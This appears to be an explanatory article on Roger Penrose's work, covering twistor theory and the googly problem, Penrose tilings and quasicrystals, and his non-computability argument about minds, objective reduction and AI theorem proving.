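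Twistor theory can also produce solutions to the equations of physics without solving them directly. The simplest case is the wave equation, and the formula goes back to Harry Bateman in 1904. Let *s* = *Z*₃/*Z*₂, which labels the points on an event's line, and let

*u* = (*t* + *z*) + (*x* + *iy*)*s* and *v* = (*x* − *iy*) + (*t* − *z*)*s*.

These are the brackets in the incidence relation divided by *Z*₂. Any complex function *f*(*u*, *v*, *s*) that is smooth apart from some isolated singularities can be integrated over *s* around a loop that encloses some of them. The result depends only on the event and satisfies the wave equation, because *f* already satisfies the equation for each fixed value of *s*. Its second derivative in *t* minus its second derivative in *z* equals 4*s* times its mixed derivative in *u* and *v*, and so does the sum of its second derivatives in *x* and *y*.

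Penrose generalised the formula to massless fields of any spin, including light and weak gravitational waves. But many different functions give the same field, because adding a function with no singularities inside the loop leaves the integral unchanged. In the 1970s the Oxford geometers and physicists worked out that the field corresponds to a cohomology class, a kind of mathematical object Penrose later used to explain the impossible triangle.

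Strong gravity needs a different method because gravity is itself a source of gravity, so adding two solutions of Einstein's equations does not generally give a third. In 1976 Penrose overcame this problem for some gravitational fields by bending twistor space. The process can be pictured as cutting the space into two overlapping pieces and gluing them back together with a slight shift. The shift breaks the straight lines that crossed the join, and a family of curves replaces them. Each curve represents an event, and two events lie on the same light ray if their curves meet. With some extra structure to fix distances, the result is a curved space-time that automatically satisfies Einstein's equations for empty space. Penrose called this the "nonlinear graviton", after the hypothetical particle of gravity, and told Bhavana that it was probably the part of twistor theory that pleased him most.

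In 1977 Ward did something similar for Yang–Mills fields, which generalise electromagnetism and describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. He left twistor space as it was and attached a small vector space to each of its points. The way these spaces fit together encodes the field. Atiyah, Vladimir Drinfeld, Nigel Hitchin and Yuri Manin soon used Ward's method to construct all instantons, a class of Yang–Mills solutions important in quantum theory and geometry. Ward later noticed that many equations with exact solutions, including some that describe solitary waves, are special cases of the equations his construction solves.

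These results mattered more to mathematicians than to physicists. In *Twistor Theory After 25 Years*, Penrose admitted that the theory's successes had been "almost entirely in applications within mathematics". He compared it to William Rowan Hamilton's reformulation of Newton's mechanics, which changed none of the physics but was available when physicists needed it for quantum theory. Adamo writes in *Lectures on twistor theory* (2017) that work on the physics had largely stalled by the late 1980s.

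### Witten and the scattering of particles

The revival came from string theory, which replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. In the Bhavana interview Penrose had said that he would not be surprised if significant links with twistors turned up, though he saw none at the time. The American physicist Edward Witten found such a link in 2003. That year Penrose gave lectures at Princeton criticising string theory as a "fashion", but Graham Farmelo's *Meeting the king of the twistor* reports that Witten's work delighted him.

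Witten studied scattering amplitudes, the numbers physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. Physicists usually add up contributions from Feynman diagrams, each showing one way the collision could happen. For gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, the number of diagrams grows very quickly. Even in the simplest approximation, there are 220 diagrams for two gluons turning into four and more than ten million for two turning into eight. Yet in some cases the sum reduces to a single short formula. Building on work by V. P. Nair, Witten showed why this simplicity is easier to see in twistor space. In the simplest cases, the twistors of all the gluons must lie on one line, and in more complicated cases on a curve. He proposed a string theory in twistor space that produces these curves and the corresponding amplitudes.

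Researchers have since found similar formulas for collisions involving any number of gluons or gravitons. Hodges's twistor diagrams contributed to the discovery of the amplituhedron, a geometric object whose volume gives scattering amplitudes in a simplified theory. Atiyah and colleagues note, however, that the twistor string theories are defined only as a series of successive approximations, and nobody has shown that they work at every order. Twistors have become a good way to calculate with existing theories, but they have not yet produced the quantum theory of gravity Penrose was hoping for.

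### The googly problem

The main obstacle is that the nonlinear graviton describes only half of the gravitational field. In empty space the only curvature is Weyl curvature, which splits into left-handed and right-handed parts, like polarised light. Penrose's construction makes one part zero. In a real space-time each part is the complex conjugate of the other, so if one is zero, both are. The construction's curved solutions therefore have complex coordinates or replace time with a fourth direction in space.

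Penrose called this the googly problem, after a cricket ball that spins the opposite way to what the bowler's action suggests. A mirror-image twistor space gives the other handedness, but one cannot simply use both. Penrose compared doing so to describing positively charged particles by their positions and negatively charged ones by their momenta. Some photons are also mixtures of left- and right-handed states, so they would belong in neither space. He took seriously the possibility that gravity distinguishes left from right, as the weak nuclear force does. In *Roger Penrose's Unfinished Business*, Barss describes him still working on the problem at 93, using pairs of twistors and an eight-dimensional number system called the split octonions.

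In July 2026, *Schwarzschild black holes from twistor space* (Adamo, Araneda and colleagues, 2026) gave the first exact solution of the googly problem for a particular black hole, the non-rotating one described by Schwarzschild's solution. It met the three conditions the paper set for solving the problem: it used only one twistor space, imposed only conditions that are natural for complex functions, and produced a solution of Einstein's equations without anyone having to solve them.

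They started from Hawking's old observation that Schwarzschild's solution can be thought of as combining a left-handed solution and a right-handed one. They built the twistor space of the right-handed solution and placed inside it a surface that represents the left-handed one. The surface does not fit the complex structure of that twistor space everywhere, so they kept only the part where it does. This part has two complex dimensions, or four real ones, although one would expect it to have only one complex dimension. It also has a natural geometry, which becomes Schwarzschild's when distances are rescaled by a factor that varies from point to point.

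This shows that a single twistor space can hold both halves of a real gravitational field. But physicists already knew Schwarzschild's solution, and the construction depends on a special geometric structure that most gravitational fields lack. Rotating black holes have that structure, so they are an obvious next case. There is still no method for gravitational fields in general, and twistor theory cannot serve as a fundamental theory of gravity without one.

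### From 20,426 tiles to two

Penrose fitted shapes together when he was bored with other work. He was interested in how simple local rules could produce great complexity on a large scale, as he believed they did in the universe. He knew Johannes Kepler's seventeenth-century drawings of pentagon patterns from a book his father owned, though he was not thinking of them when he designed his own.

In 1961 the logician Hao Wang asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if a given set of tiles can cover the plane. He conjectured that any set that can cover the plane can also do so in a repeating pattern. If that were true, one could decide by trying larger and larger patches until either no patch fitted or a repeating block appeared. But in 1964 his student Robert Berger proved that no procedure works for every set, a result that Penrose later used in his argument about minds. It follows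 that some sets cover the plane only without repeating, and Berger constructed one with 20,426 tiles. Raphael Robinson reduced the number to six in 1971.

Penrose found a different set of six by dividing a pentagon into six smaller pentagons, which leaves gaps round the edge. When he repeated the division, he could fill the gaps with more pentagons, stars, thin diamonds and a shape he called a justice cap. He published this set in 1974 and soon reduced it to two tiles, either a pair of rhombuses or a kite and a dart. Martin Gardner made them famous in *Scientific American* in 1977.

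The kite has three angles of 72 degrees and one of 144. The dart is shaped like an arrowhead, with angles of 72 degrees at the point, 36 at each wing tip and 216 at the notch. Both have two long and two short sides. The ratio of the long sides to the short ones is the golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618.

A kite fits into the notch of a dart to make a rhombus, and copies of a rhombus can cover the plane in a repeating pattern. The matching rules prevent this by colouring the corners. The kite's point and blunt corner are black, and its other two corners are white. The dart's wing tips are black, and its point and notch are white. Tiles must meet along whole edges, and corners that touch must be the same colour, so the kite's blunt corner cannot go into the dart's notch.

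### Why the pattern never repeats

A kite divides into two smaller kites and two half-darts, and a dart into one smaller kite and two half-darts. The half-darts join up with those of neighbouring tiles. Counting two halves as one dart, *K* kites and *D* darts become 2*K* + *D* kites and *K* + *D* darts. Starting from one kite, this gives 2 kites and 1 dart, then 5 and 3, 13 and 8, and 34 and 21. Repeating the process and enlarging the result produces arbitrarily large, correctly matched patches, so the tiles can cover the whole plane.

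If *r* is the ratio of kites to darts, the next subdivision changes it to (2*r* + 1)/(*r* + 1). The ratio stays the same only if *r*² = *r* + 1, and the positive solution is φ. Each subdivision multiplies the difference between the ratio and φ by about 0.38/(*r* + 1), so the ratio approaches φ quickly. The first four values are 2, 1.667, 1.625 and 1.619. Starting from a dart gives the same limit.

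The matching rules also make the process reversible. In any correct tiling of the plane, the kites and darts group in exactly one way into larger kites and darts, which obey the same rules and so can be grouped again, without end. Every tiling is therefore made of kites and darts as large as we like, and the larger they are, the closer the ratio of small kites to small darts inside each one is to φ. The ratio for the whole plane is exactly φ. If the tiling repeated a finite block, this ratio would be the number of kites in the block divided by the number of darts, a fraction of whole numbers. But φ is irrational. If it equalled *p*/*q* in lowest terms, then, because φ = 1/(φ − 1), it would also equal *q*/(*p* − *q*), which is impossible because that fraction has a smaller denominator.

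This rules out a repeating block, but a pattern might still match itself when shifted in just one direction. The grouping excludes that too, because there is only one way to group the tiles, so a shift that preserved the tiling would also preserve all the larger tiles. Once these are much bigger than the shift, a shifted tile would partly overlap its original position instead of landing on another tile.

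There are infinitely many different kite-and-dart tilings, but any finite patch from one of them appears infinitely often in all of them, so a finite patch is not enough to tell which tiling it belongs to. According to MacTutor, there is always another copy within twice the patch's diameter.

### Quasicrystals

A repeating pattern can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth. Crystallographers assumed that atoms in a crystal repeat regularly, so they thought fivefold symmetry was impossible. In 1982 Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese and saw sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. The sharp spots indicated that the atoms were arranged in an orderly way, but the tenfold symmetry meant that the arrangement could not repeat. He and three colleagues published the result in 1984, and he won the 2011 Nobel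 Prize in Chemistry for discovering what are now called quasicrystals.

Penrose tilings had already shown that order without repetition was possible. In 1981 Nicolaas de Bruijn proved that they are projections of a regular lattice in five dimensions, which helps explain why they produce sharp diffraction spots. The crystallographer Alan Mackay produced such spots in 1982 by diffracting light with a Penrose tiling. But the tilings did not lead to Shechtman's discovery. He later told Penrose that he had known about them but had not been thinking of them.

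Penrose had doubted that nature could make such materials. When audiences asked whether his tilings meant a new kind of crystallography, he agreed that they did in theory. But someone laying the tiles can follow the rules at every step and still get stuck much later, and he did not see how atoms could avoid this without information about distant parts of the pattern. Paul Steinhardt, one of the physicists who developed the theory of quasicrystals, showed him diffraction pictures at a conference in Jerusalem. Penrose told Bhavana that he found them startling but was not completely surprised. He still thought that the growth of quasicrystals might involve a quantum effect acting over a distance. In 1996 Petra Gummelt showed that overlapping copies of one ten-sided tile can reproduce a Penrose tiling. This suggested a less exotic explanation, in which atoms might form the pattern by packing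 in as many copies of a favoured cluster as possible.

### Later uses and the hat

Penrose tilings now pave the entrance to Oxford's Mathematical Institute and a pedestrian street in Helsinki. In 2023 Zhi Li and Latham Boyle used superpositions of the tilings to construct a code for quantum computing, where information must survive damage to part of the system. Every finite patch of one Penrose tiling also occurs in all the others, so a damaged region doesn't identify the tiling it came from, and the surrounding tiles contain enough information to restore the region.

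After Penrose found his pair of tiles, it remained unknown whether a single tile could also cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. In March 2023 David Smith, an amateur mathematician in Yorkshire, and three colleagues announced that a thirteen-sided shape he had discovered, the "hat", does this. The hat needs no matching rules beyond its outline, but some of the tiles have to be turned over. Two months later the same four announced a related shape, the "spectre", which does the same without any tiles being turned over.

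## The turn to minds and computers from the 1980s

Penrose had believed since his first year at Cambridge that mathematical understanding is more than computation, but he did little with the idea for over thirty years. He set it out in 1989 in *The Emperor's New Mind*, a popular book that started a long dispute with logicians, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

### A broadcast and a popular book

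In a later reply to critics, Penrose (1996) recalled that when Steen's logic course changed his mind about computation, he was a thorough rationalist and atheist with no mystical belief to defend. He still thought that brains obey the laws of physics, and concluded that if a brain does something no computation can do, those laws must include something non-computable. He could find no such thing in existing theories.

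Penrose had long wanted to write a semi-popular book about the science that excited him. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), he explained that an edition of the BBC television series *Horizon* finally prompted him to write it. In the programme, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and others made "some rather extreme and outrageous statements". Penrose decided to add his own view of the mind to the planned book.

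The programme's identity is uncertain. In *Kto skonstruuje myślącą istotę, będzie miał wszystkie prawa i obowiązki Boga*, an interview with Piotr Szymczak, Penrose named the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as another guest and placed the broadcast in the late 1980s. In a later interview, summarised by The Daily Grail, he remembered it as a radio talk. He recalled Minsky and Fredkin saying that, in the time it took someone to walk up to two computers in conversation, the computers would exchange more thoughts than the human race has ever had. Getty Images' *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* is a *Horizon* clip from March 1982 in which Fredkin ranks AI with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. It may come from the programme Penrose saw, but its date doesn't match the one he gave.

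*The Emperor's New Mind* won the Science Book Prize in 1990. Penrose had hoped it would draw young people into science, but he told Koval, in *Congratulations to Sir Roger Penrose*, that almost all the letters he received came from retired people. Some teachers liked the physics but would not use the book in courses because of its contentious material on the mind, and they suggested an edition without it. Penrose told Publishers Weekly, in *A Guide to Nearly Everything* (2005), that he had thought he could simply cut that material out. The project took eight years and became *The Road to Reality*.

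The hostility of some scientists and philosophers surprised Penrose. He told Szymczak that AI researchers seemed to take the book as a personal attack and often criticised views he did not hold. He wrote *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) to clear up the misunderstandings, but found that it produced even more.

Both books draw on Penrose's Platonism, the belief that mathematical truths exist independently of the people who discover them. In a debate at Cambridge in 1994, Hawking called Penrose a Platonist and himself a positivist, someone who asks only whether a theory predicts the results of measurements. In the lecture *Space-time and Cosmology* (1995), Penrose described the physical world as emerging from a timeless world of mathematics. It was the first of three lectures that became *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997), which includes responses by Hawking and the philosophers Abner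 Shimony and Nancy Cartwright. The argument about computers requires much less Platonism, only the assumption that any given computation either stops or does not, whatever anyone believes about it.

### The argument in *Shadows of the Mind*

A computer told to search for two even numbers with an odd sum will never stop, while a person sees at once that there are none. Penrose used this example with Szymczak to illustrate what he means by understanding. The example proves little by itself, since a better program could find the general proof, whereas the argument in *Shadows* is meant to apply to every program.

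All the computations that act on a whole number can be numbered, and *C*(*q*, *n*) is computation number *q* acting on *n*. Suppose a procedure *A* contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given *q* and *n*, *A* stops if it establishes that *C*(*q*, *n*) never stops. Suppose also that *A* is sound, meaning that it never concludes that a computation runs forever when that computation in fact stops.

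Now give *A* the same number twice. *A*(*n*, *n*) is a computation that acts on the single number *n*, so it must be somewhere on the list. If it is number *k*, then *A*(*n*, *n*) = *C*(*k*, *n*) for every *n*. Setting *n* equal to *k* gives

*A*(*k*, *k*) = *C*(*k*, *k*).

If this computation stopped, *A* would have established that it never stops, and *A* would be wrong. Since *A* is sound, the computation never stops. *A* cannot establish this, because it would have to stop to do so. But we have just established it, so *A* does not contain all our methods.

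The last step works only if we know that *A* is sound. Penrose therefore concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued more broadly from Gödel's theorem that no machine can be a complete model of a mind.

### The dispute over soundness

In 1995 the journal *Psyche* held a symposium on *Shadows*, and Penrose replied to nine commentators the next year. The logician Solomon Feferman had found several technical mistakes. In the worst, Penrose had confused the consistency of a formal system with omega-consistency, a stronger property. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings. His main argument did not depend on the mistake.

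A more serious objection is that our methods might be an algorithm whose soundness we cannot recognise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised it against this kind of argument in 1960. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect this. If a sound formal system *F* captures human reasoning, *F* cannot prove its own consistency, so neither can we. This inability would hardly be surprising if *F* were as complicated as a brain.

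Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* that we would recognise a formal system that captured our mathematical reasoning as sound, because we could check its axioms and rules one by one and would never rely on a rule we found dubious. Chalmers replied that a simulated brain or a neural network has no neat list of axioms. A theorem of logic guarantees an equivalent system with axioms and rules, but a single rule in it might be as hard to understand as the whole network.

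In his reply Penrose accepted that an algorithm of this kind was logically possible but thought it very unlikely. It would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot, and such questions made no difference to the survival of our remote ancestors. Natural selection could more plausibly have favoured a general capacity to understand. He also argued that AI researchers could not answer him by appealing to such an algorithm. They may be unable to understand how a robot that has learnt from experience works, but they know the procedures they used to build and train it, and he believed one could construct the relevant formal system from those.

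The point about evolution is reasonable, but it is about likelihood and so cannot be part of a proof. The point about training is weaker, because engineers can know every step by which they trained a network and still be unable to tell whether every statement it produces is true.

*Shadows* contains another argument, which does not require inspecting *F*. Chalmers thought it more interesting and noted that most reviewers had missed it. Suppose that my methods of proof are exactly those of *F*. I trust my methods, so on this supposition *F* is sound. Adding the statement "I am *F*" gives a larger system, *F*′, which is also sound. The Gödel sentence of *F*′ must then be true, and *F*′ cannot prove it. But I have derived that sentence from the supposition that I am *F*, and *F*′ is supposed to contain everything I can derive from that supposition. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*, whichever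 system *F* is.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the assumption that a reasoner can know its own methods are sound. Drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another contributor, he considers any reasoner that can do arithmetic and keep track of its own beliefs. For such a reasoner, there is a sentence *G* that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe *G*. If the reasoner believed *G*, it would also believe that it believed *G*, and its beliefs would contradict one another. A reasoner certain of its own consistency can follow this argument and conclude that it does not believe *G*. It has then shown that *G* is true, so it believes *G* and is inconsistent. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer. On this view, people may be sound but cannot be certain that they are.

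Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if the reasoner makes assertions only about whether particular computations stop, because *G* is not such an assertion. He imagined an oracle that answers all such questions correctly and privately believes that its answers are right. The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction. But the oracle is non-computable from the start, so the example does not test the disputed step, in which someone supposes "I am *F*" and then uses that self-trust to derive something new.

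### Mistakes, finite lives and new physics

Several commentators objected that real mathematicians are not sound. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, cited Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem and Gottlob Frege's inconsistent foundation for set theory. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument was about what they can establish in principle. He thought mistakes could be judged only against an ideal standard of proof.

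This leaves a gap between the ideal and the mathematicians who aim at it. Penrose granted that it might "seem not unreasonable" for mathematicians to be computational even if their ideal is not, but asked how a merely computational being could recognise such an ideal and come close to it. However, a computer can approximate many things it cannot calculate exactly, and Penrose's conclusion about physics depends on actual brains, not ideal ones.

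The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that non-computability could never show in anyone's behaviour, because a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime and some program could produce exactly that output. Penrose replied that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from learning anything from a finite number of observations. A program with a stored answer for every possible conversation would also have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and whoever filled it with correct mathematical answers would need the understanding in question.

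Minsky believed that existing physics could explain the mind, and that Penrose's search for a new basic principle was a distraction from the detailed work of finding out how thinking happens. Hawking was also sceptical. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) reports his summary of Penrose's argument, which was that consciousness and quantum gravity are both mysteries, so they must be related. Penrose answered such complaints by saying that physics needs a new theory anyway, because quantum mechanics cannot explain what happens in a measurement. He agreed that psychology and biology would also be needed.

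### Gravity and superposition

Penrose's physical proposal goes back to the question of why nobody sees a piece of chalk in two places at once, which he had failed to hear Dirac answer. In standard quantum mechanics, a superposition changes smoothly and predictably until someone makes a measurement, when a single outcome appears at random. The theory does not specify what counts as a measurement.

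According to objective reduction, large superpositions end by themselves, whether or not anyone is looking. General relativity gives the chalk in each position its own slightly different curved space-time, and Penrose argued that a superposition of two space-times is unstable. It lasts for a time of about

τ ≈ *ħ*/*E*,

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of matter. For a ball of mass *m* and radius *r* in two well-separated places, *E* is roughly *Gm*²/*r*. A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would settle in about a tenth of a second. Since the mass grows as the cube of the radius, *E* grows as its fifth power. A droplet ten times wider would settle in about a millionth of a second, and one ten times narrower would take two or three hours.

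The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had arrived at a very similar formula in the 1980s. In Diósi's theory the outcome is random. Penrose suggests instead that some non-computable law selects it, though he described his reasons for expecting one as "far from conclusive". Such a law need not be random or mysterious. In *Shadows* he used Berger's theorem on tilings to describe a toy universe whose future is completely fixed but which no computer can predict, because each state depends on whether a certain set of tiles can cover the plane.

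### Microtubules and the experiments

*The Emperor's New Mind* did not identify a part of the brain where this could happen. A nerve signal disturbs so much of its surroundings that a superposition would be lost almost immediately. Penrose told Closer to Truth, in *Roger Penrose and Me*, that the book was "a failure in that particular respect". Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, read it and wrote to him about microtubules, which Penrose had never heard of. These are tiny tubes inside cells, made of the protein tubulin. In neurons they help control the strength of the connections between cells.

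In the theory Hameroff and Penrose developed, tubulin molecules enter a superposition of shapes that extends over thousands of neurons. When the superposition reaches the limit set by objective reduction, it collapses to one pattern, and many connections change together. They estimated in 1996 that a superposition of about 20 billion tubulins would last 25 milliseconds, a plausible length for a step in conscious thought.

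In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that collisions with nearby molecules and ions would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, more than a hundred billion times shorter than the required hundredths of a second. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the superposed states were much further apart. Their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They reached hundredths of a second only by assuming that layers of ions and ordered water protect the microtubules, which nobody has demonstrated in a living brain.

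Objective reduction has been easier to test than the theory of consciousness built on it. In models like Diósi's, collapse gives charged particles small random kicks, which make them emit radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In 2020 they reported less radiation than predicted by the simplest model, which has no adjustable parameters. This does not rule out Penrose's proposal, which specifies how long a superposition lasts but not the process that ends it, and so does not have to predict the radiation.

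In 2025 physicists in Vienna reported interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. Each cluster behaved as if it had travelled by several paths at once. The result agreed with quantum mechanics but did not rule out Penrose's proposal, because his formula would allow such a light object to stay in superposition for years. A decisive experiment would require a much heavier object.

The evidence from biology is indirect. In 2024 a group at Wellesley College in Massachusetts found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules have some part in anaesthesia, but ordinary chemistry could account for it. Chalmers had raised a more basic difficulty in 1995, that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should produce inner experience as why a computation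 should.

### Penrose on AI, and the proofs of 2026

Many critics of AI accept that a computer could imitate a conscious brain perfectly and deny only that it would be conscious. Penrose goes further and holds that no computation can even simulate the physical activity that produces awareness. He told Szymczak that someone might eventually build a conscious machine that used non-computable quantum effects, though he disliked the idea and was glad it seemed remote. He thought its makers would be morally responsible for it, and he could not understand why AI researchers who believed they were close to success worried so little about this.

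Penrose (2019), in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, again used examples from chess and mathematics to argue against the idea that computation could reproduce a human brain. In a chess example from *Shadows*, the computer Deep Thought was safe behind a wall of pawns, but it used one of them to capture a rook, which opened the wall and lost the game. In a 2024 conversation, published as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he still maintained that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. Most people in computing disagree. Aaronson (2016), in *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to Penrose at a symposium in Minnesota, reported that the usual answer among computer scientists and AI researchers was "obviously yes".

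Some of what Penrose expected of computers has turned out to be wrong. *Shadows* includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that no computer-controlled robot could really talk so fluently and intelligently. Language models now do so routinely. He also thought that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine's lack of understanding, most clearly in mathematics. In 2026 AI produced proofs of several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. His reply to Maudlin, that the understanding belongs to whoever supplied the answers, is hard to apply to a proof no human had found.

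The Riemann hypothesis can be stated as a claim that a certain computation never stops, which is the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every positive whole number *n* add up to no more than *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A computer could check each number in turn and stop at the first failure, so the hypothesis is true exactly when the computer never stops.

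Penrose argued that no single sound procedure contains every method open to human mathematicians. He never argued that computers could not prove particular theorems, however difficult, since a mechanical search through all possible proofs will eventually find any theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms. Computers' successes in proving theorems, however many, therefore cannot refute his argument. They also cannot answer the objection that people may be unable to recognise that their own methods are sound.
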